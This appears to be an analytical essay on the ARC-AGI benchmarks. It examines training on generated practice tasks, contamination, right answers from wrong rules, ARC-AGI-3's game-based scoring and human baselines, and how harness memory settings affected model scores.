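CompressARC starts from random numbers for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the grids it is given, then uses that description to fill in the missing one. Chollet had predicted in 2019 that applying Occam's razor in this way, by choosing the simplest rule that fits the examples, would not generalise well. That seems to be true of most tasks, but CompressARC's score suggests that the simplest rule is enough for about a fifth of those in ARC-AGI-1.

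The Tiny Recursive Model guesses the answer and then improves its guess in up to 16 steps. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The network learned from the public training tasks and the examples in the evaluation tasks, with the test answers hidden.

These results are impressive in Chollet's terms because the networks' experience is small and the researchers know exactly what it was. The networks do have some prior knowledge, because their designers built in assumptions, such as how grids are laid out. All three also scored at least four-fifths lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In 2026 a larger network, with 76 million adjustable numbers, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, according to Faisal. It was also trained from scratch, so it had no earlier training, but its training may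 still have included generated puzzles.

### How to practise for secret tasks

Chollet had tried to design ARC so that practising on similar tasks would not help. The 2019 guidelines say a test should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. Chollet criticised the C-test because a developer could work out the one program that generates all its items. The ARC tasks were handmade, each with its own rule, and Chollet expected more of them to be hard to generate.

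It turned out to be quite easy. Beger and colleagues describe two projects, RE-ARC and ARC-GEN, that provide a program for each of the 400 public training tasks. Each program can produce any number of new examples of its task. One fixed ARC-GEN collection has about 250 per task, or 100,000 in all. These are new examples of old rules, but a language model can also invent new rules:

1. The model writes a rule as a short program, such as "colour each row by the position of its grey cell, then turn the grid upside down".
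2. A computer runs the program on random grids to make examples.
3. A model sees three of the examples and tries to work out the output for a fourth. The program already provides the right answer, so no person has to mark it.
4. The developer trains the model on its successful attempts and repeats the process with new rules.

A developer can train a model on similar material without seeing the private tasks. Those tasks are new, but they use the same small set of ideas as the public ones, such as symmetry, counting and contact. Vakde says that the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks contain every concept needed for the evaluation tasks. If a test had 100 basic ideas and each task combined two of them, there would be only 4,950 possible pairs, and a developer could generate thousands of examples of each. Real tasks are more varied, but few will be unfamiliar to a model that has been trained on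 most of the likely combinations.

Keeping the test tasks secret therefore does not rule out training on similar ones here either. Chollet and colleagues say that a model can "overfit" even a well-designed test if the public and private tasks are too similar, and that this is now happening with both versions of their own test, ARC-AGI. They could not tell whether AI companies had done it deliberately.

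### Gemini 3 and the colour code

Their main evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at greater length. ARC files store colours as digits, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The Foundation tests models by sending only grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Gemini nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta.

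The model was almost certainly not guessing. The code is arbitrary, so assigning two of the ten colours to these digits at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC material is well represented in the model's training data, enough for the model to recognise the format from the digits alone.

Gemini's knowledge of the colour code is not strong evidence of cheating, because a model could learn the code from the web without its developer doing anything special. The code has been public since 2019 and appears in the published data, in research papers and in many programs written for the contests. Knowing it does not show that Gemini had seen any secret task or practised on generated ones. It also doesn't show how much the familiarity raised Gemini's score, which Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure.

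Researchers could estimate this with a counterfactual test like the one with shuffled alphabets. They would replace the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols and measure how far a model's accuracy falls.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A high score may reflect practice, but a model can also get a grid right for the wrong reason. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the tallest shape", but in every example the tallest shape also has the most cells. A model that keeps the shape with the most cells may produce the correct grid without understanding the task.

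To study this, Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell released ConceptARC in 2023. It consists of fairly easy tasks in the ARC format, grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A person who understands a concept should solve most of the tasks in its group. People did much better than the best contest programs and GPT-4, which often solved one task but failed others about the same concept.

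In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave ConceptARC to reasoning models and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. Some models matched people's accuracy when the grids came as text, but their rules often relied on superficial patterns and captured the intended idea much less often than people's did. When the grids came as pictures, the models often described a suitable rule but produced the wrong grid, so accuracy alone understated their ability to infer rules.

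As with letter strings, an unintended rule isn't always a mistake, and people sometimes give one too. The finding is still important because such a rule fails when the tallest shape isn't the one with the most cells. A model's stated rule may also differ from whatever produced its answer.

Beger and colleagues avoid relying on the model's explanation by testing what it can do with a rule. They gave five models from early 2026 the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and besides the usual question they set five others:

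- Write a program that applies the rule.
- Look at five new pairs of grids and say which follow the rule.
- Make up a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a pair that breaks it.
- Start from an output grid and find an input that could have produced it.

In the task with the grey cells, the last question might show a green row, a red row and a yellow row. The answer would be a grid with its grey cells on the right, on the left and in the middle. Someone who has understood the rule should find this no harder than the original question.

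The three commercial models solved 84% to 89% of the tasks in the usual way. But each of the five models answered all five extra questions correctly on only 21% to 58% of tasks. GPT-5.4 did so on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 tasks in both runs. Models also often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

As with *Humanity's First Exam*, some of this drop comes from requiring every answer to be right. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of five questions correctly would get all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the highest score, 58%, is compatible with a model that does about as well on each new question as on the original one. But if a model really understood the rule, its successes should not be independent. It should usually pass all five questions on the tasks it understands and fail most of them on the others.

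Beger and colleagues then wrote 50 new tasks. The models answered all five extra questions correctly only 1% to 8% of the time on these tasks. They may have scored lower because the old tasks were more familiar. But the researchers also think the new tasks are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, and nobody has measured how well ordinary people do on them or on the extra questions. Most of the models also ran at low effort settings.

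### Better reasoning or better preparation

The results have led to two opposite conclusions. One is that ARC-AGI detected real progress. ARC Prize (2025), reviewing that year's contest, says the test pinpointed the arrival of reasoning systems in 2024. The other conclusion, found in the headline of The Decoder's 2025 article, is that developers optimised for the test until its scores meant little. A later article by The Decoder combines the two, attributing the high scores largely to the software around the models but saying that reaching them took real breakthroughs.

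The case for progress is strongest for the jump in late 2024. The public tasks had been online for five years by then, and language models trained on the web during that time still did badly, so exposure to the puzzles was evidently not enough. Unlike those earlier models, o3 could work through a problem at length. Reasoning models soon did well at other things too, and Chollet and colleagues mention successes in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad and in a leading programming contest. They credit such systems with some fluid intelligence, but think it works only in areas where the model already has enough knowledge.

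The rise from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to interpret. Open language models and harnesses both improved a great deal between the two contests. Developers also had another year to generate practice tasks and to learn from the previous winners' published programs. The final score does not show how much of the gain came from better models, which should be useful elsewhere, and how much came from practice, which may help only with coloured grids.

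The tiny networks show most clearly how little an ARC score can mean on its own. In 2019 Chollet speculated that a program with human-level scores would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he admitted that nobody had yet checked whether scores on the puzzles predict anything else. The Tiny Recursive Model is far below human level, but its 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is more than twice icecuber's score and, by Vakde's account of similar results, better than many language models. The model can't read a sentence or add up a bill, so a chatbot with the same score must get those abilities from something the score doesn't measure.

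*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This objection applies less to Chollet's definition than to testing it with a single, well-known format, because each new set of tasks is a little less new once developers know the format.

Chollet had noticed another limitation of the format in 2019. People usually solve problems by trying something and seeing what happens, but a test taker who sees three fixed examples can't do this. Chollet suggested letting the test taker request any number of new inputs, giving it feedback on each answer, and scoring it by how much feedback it needed before it got every answer right. That would measure learning more directly, and the Foundation moved in this direction with the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

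## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unknown game without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the coloured-grid puzzles with small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how many moves it takes to win.

### Playing without rules

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, although a game may allow only some of these. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Reaching a winning position starts the next level, and every game has at least six levels. People see the grid as a picture, while models receive it as text. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

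The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four things a player has to do: explore, work out how the game responds, decide what the goal is, and plan moves to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* mentions a game called ka59, in which the player has to discover that two outlines on the grid are targets and that they can switch to a second character.

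The designers avoided anything a player might recognise from elsewhere, such as letters, numbers, pictures of keys, or green to mean "go". They gave the games codes like ka59 because a descriptive name might reveal the goal. The first level of each game is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes completes it. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers aimed for games in which random play would solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

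They had a practical reason to worry about blind search. In a 2025 preview contest, the winning program was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and then tried as many of those as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games without working out what any of them was about.

### Keeping the hidden games different

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. The Foundation uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for its yearly contest. Developers could prepare for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by generating huge numbers of similar puzzles, so the Foundation made the hidden games unlike the public ones, with few mechanics in common.

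The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could play both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

This check catches near-copies, but two games can share most of their logic and still count as different. Suppose each of two games needs its own 200-line program, for a total of 400 lines. The games count as too similar only if a single program of 200 lines or fewer can play both. If the two programs share 150 lines, a joint program needs about 250 lines, which is only 37.5% shorter than 400, so the games pass.

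### What "humans solve 100%" means

At launch, the Foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. These two figures measure different things. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% means only that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, five of which are shown here.

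| Game | People who played | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Over all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Most of the other attempts got through at least one level.

A critic who writes as momom2 calls the contrast between 100% and 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation adjusted its measures until they gave the result it wanted. The critic is right that the two figures aren't comparable, but the accusation of intent goes too far. If two successes in ten were enough for people, the equivalent figure for a model would be the share of games it finished at least twice in ten attempts. The 1% is instead an average over all games that also penalises wasted moves.

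A fairer comparison scores humans and AI systems the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. So the gap in March was between about 48% and less than 1%, which is still enormous.

The testers were ordinary people. François Chollet, replying to critics on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that many were unemployed or under-employed, whereas other AI tests often use people with doctorates as the standard. The testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished.

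### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took on the same level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

To discourage trial and error, the Foundation squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that takes twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. The Foundation also weights each level by its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first.

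Here is a game with five levels, to keep the arithmetic short. The numbers of actions are invented.

| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | did not finish | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 7 |

The model scores 7/15, or 47%, although it finished four of the five levels. The final result is the average over all games.

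ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the human figure for each level as the median among first-time players who completed it, or the slower of the middle two if an even number did. Two of twelve people completed the last level of sp80, so its human figure comes from the slower of those two. Because people who got stuck are excluded, the standard on hard levels is higher than the typical player's performance.

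The Foundation originally based the human figure for each level on the second-best player, but changed this in April 2026 because one lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard. It also began giving a little extra credit for beating the human figure, which can offset a weak result on another level of the same game. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

To save money, the Foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finishes at this limit scores only 1/25, or 4%, so a model stopped there loses little on that level. But the levels come in order, so a model stopped on an early level can't attempt the later ones, where it might have caught up.

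Counting actions also favours a player who thinks a lot and moves little. A model can write thousands of words between two moves without lowering its score. The human testers had little reason to save moves, because pressing a key takes almost no effort and they were paid for finishing games, however many moves they used. A model that needs fewer actions than people has learned from less experience of the game, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. But it may have used far more computing, and the score doesn't account for what it learned in training.

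### From below 1% to 100%

Scores stayed very low for the first few months, then rose faster than on either earlier version.

| Model | Date | Foundation's standard harness (%) | Provider's own memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
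| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |

Most of the later figures come from Faisal's report on the December results. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% score for Fable 5.2. The model evidently had the provider's memory features for that score, since its standard score was 81.2%.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%, to find out why the spring models did so badly. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory. In one game it decided that part of the screen was a progress timer and spent its opening moves clicking around on that assumption. GPT-5.5 had better ideas but didn't stick to them. In a game about mirror images, it noticed the mirroring but then wondered whether it was playing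 Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi, so its knowledge of other games seems to have hindered it.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers, who got through about nine games in a session, cost the Foundation roughly $15 to $20 a game.

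Contest entrants had much less computing power and no access to commercial models. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on the fully hidden games. Frieder's system, which reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, ran an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The model, which nobody had trained on the test games, tried out guesses about a game in short bursts of moves. It then saved rejected ideas, confirmed rules and reusable code in files, which it could consult after its earlier input was gone.

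### What a model may remember between moves

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same games differ by 37 points. Only the harness changed, mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could keep.

OpenAI had raised this problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company found two features of the Foundation's harness that made learning difficult. First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

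The second was that when the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, a 64 by 64 grid takes 4,096 characters, so 175,000 characters hold about 42 grids. Some levels take people around 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model had finished it.

OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The new score was about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the same games.

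The Foundation had anticipated part of this argument. A harness can contain a lot of human ingenuity, which the Foundation didn't want to measure. As an extreme example of such a harness, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. In March it held that a future general AI would not need special help with a new task, so the official leaderboard should not offer any.

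The Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model run code to search its own history of the game. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The Foundation concluded that a harness's success on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't.

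The example doesn't really support that conclusion. The Foundation says the researchers worked with three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among them, so the harness did carry over to one unfamiliar game and failed to help with another. The two games also differ in difficulty. Half of the people who tried tr87 finished it, compared with two of fourteen for bp35. A simpler reading is that Opus 4.6 could work out tr87 once it could look things up in its own history, and that bp35 was too hard for it either way. Faisal reports that the same approach later won first prize for a paper in the Foundation's contest.

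### Which set-up is fair to a machine

A harness can help a model in two ways. It can supply knowledge of the games, for example by advising the model to look for mirrored shapes or to click on anything that stands out. It can also let the model store and search its earlier observations and reasoning. The first kind of help makes the score reflect the designer's intelligence as well as the model's. The second gives the model an ability that human players already have, since they remember why they made a move.

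Removing the model's reasoning after each turn is a bit like having a person with severe amnesia play the game using a notepad. That person might do badly without being a slow learner. The set-up adds a difficulty that people don't normally face, so the score partly measures how well a model takes notes. The first of the three conditions therefore fails in the opposite direction from the digit subtest of the Wechsler scale, where the set-up removes a difficulty that people face.

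Results at different effort settings, which control how long the model thinks, fit this explanation.

| GPT-6 Astra's effort setting | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Longer thinking raised the score by 24 points in the standard harness but made almost no difference when the model kept its reasoning. One would expect this if the model spends much of the extra effort in the standard harness rediscovering what it had already worked out. Higher thinking settings also cost less in total because the model needed fewer moves.

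Fortune (2026) reported that a draft of OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI said that such adjustments are normal and that the harness and reasoning level affect results. In the table, the Foundation's figures are 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. Since the Foundation runs each setting only once, a one-point difference between them probably isn't meaningful.

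The standard harness is still worth keeping because it is the same for every company, and because outsiders can't inspect the reasoning that a provider's software carries from one move to the next. A model can also score high without that carried-over reasoning, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it reached 81.2% with only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and says that they measure different things.

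The score with the provider's features is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unknown game, because OpenAI built these features for its general products and they contain no advice about the games. It is harder to choose which score to use for comparing companies, because the choice changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but loses by about 2 with the providers' features.

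Most of the improvement between July and September came from the model, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. With very similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games in July, and Astra later scored over 98% on the hidden ones. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

### Practice at unfamiliar games

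That improvement could come from faster learning or from practice on similar games. A developer can have a model write thousands of small games with hidden rules and then train on them. The Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it by testing only general commercial models, but it cannot know what those models were trained on. Developers had been able to study the format since the July 2025 preview, and people had submitted nearly a million results on the public games by the time the Foundation published its human data.

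Making the hidden games different helps more here than it did with the grid puzzles, because a model that has practised on invented games still has to find out what the keys do in a new one and what counts as winning. Practice could give it habits, such as testing each key once, changing one thing at a time and writing down what happened. These are useful well beyond games, though human test-takers have also had decades to acquire them.

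The Foundation checks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and hidden games. As with Tracking AI's two tests, this requires knowing how the two sets compare in difficulty, and the Foundation has given conflicting accounts. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier for both people and AI. According to the testing policy on ARC Prize's website in November, the public games are harder, and models should score higher on the hidden set. In the Foundation's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. That fits the report's description, but if the policy is right, it would be a sign of overfitting.

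### What the scores predict

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the third condition matters. By July 2026 it had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed and settled the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether certain networks always have a set of loops that uses every connection exactly twice. Yet it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people finish in about eight minutes. Anyone who used that score to estimate the model's general reasoning would have badly underestimated it.

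The harness partly explains this, but even with its memory restored the model did worse than the average tester. Mathematical problems come with a precise statement of what counts as a solution, which the games' designers deliberately left out. It seems quite possible for a system to be brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at these games, as some people are.

Skill at the older ARC puzzles is also a poor predictor of skill at the games. ARC Prize's list includes several models from autumn 2026 that did well on ARC-AGI-2 but made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3.

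| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.5 |

The harness explains part of the jump in the last row, since Argon scored 49.8% in the standard one. But Inkling 2 Small is within 10 points of Argon on the puzzles and far behind it on the games in either harness. Either the games require some ability that the puzzles don't, or the smaller models have had more training on the puzzles.

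High scores on the games don't guarantee success at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score 97.7% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The trial covered one employer and one standard, and the models may have been far more useful than the result suggests. Still, a system that learns unknown games in fewer moves than people need might have been expected to meet that standard.

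The Foundation is more optimistic about the connection. According to Faisal, it thinks the games and AI's mathematical proofs of 2026, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, draw on the same abilities: finding a goal, planning, memory and exploration. This is hard to accept as it stands, because GPT-5.6 Sol produced a major proof while it was still failing the games.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving target

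With the games nearly solved, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

More than five years passed between the first two ARC tests, but ARC-AGI-3 came out a year after ARC-AGI-2, and ARC-AGI-4 is due about a year after that. To sceptics, it can look as if the Foundation moves the target whenever a machine hits it, much like the test committee that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo imagined in 2012.

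The Foundation accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. In the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, it defines what it measures as the remaining gap between AI and people, which is "definitionally a moving target". Across versions, its idea of general intelligence has remained the ability to learn anything a person can, as efficiently as a person does. No single test covers all of that, so each version samples a part that machines can't yet do. New versions are also useful because hidden tasks become less secret every time the Foundation sends them to a company's servers.

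Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, gives a similar answer in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He says that as long as no system can solve the test, people can be confident that none has general intelligence, but that solving it would not show that a system does.

The first half of this is sensible and answers much of the objection, because it is fair to replace a test that was never meant to be the final goal. The second half depends on the test set-up. Until July, the models failed partly because the harness kept deleting their reasoning, so a low score under those conditions could not show what they were unable to learn.

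Choosing tasks because machines fail them also means that a new version will always start with low scores, whatever the state of AI, so a low starting score doesn't by itself show how far machines have to go. The series is more than a hunt for weaknesses because ordinary people must be able to do the tasks. That rule will be difficult to keep for ARC-AGI-4, which would need tasks where at least two out of ten people with no special training come up with a new idea in a few minutes, but models that have settled famous open problems in mathematics do not.
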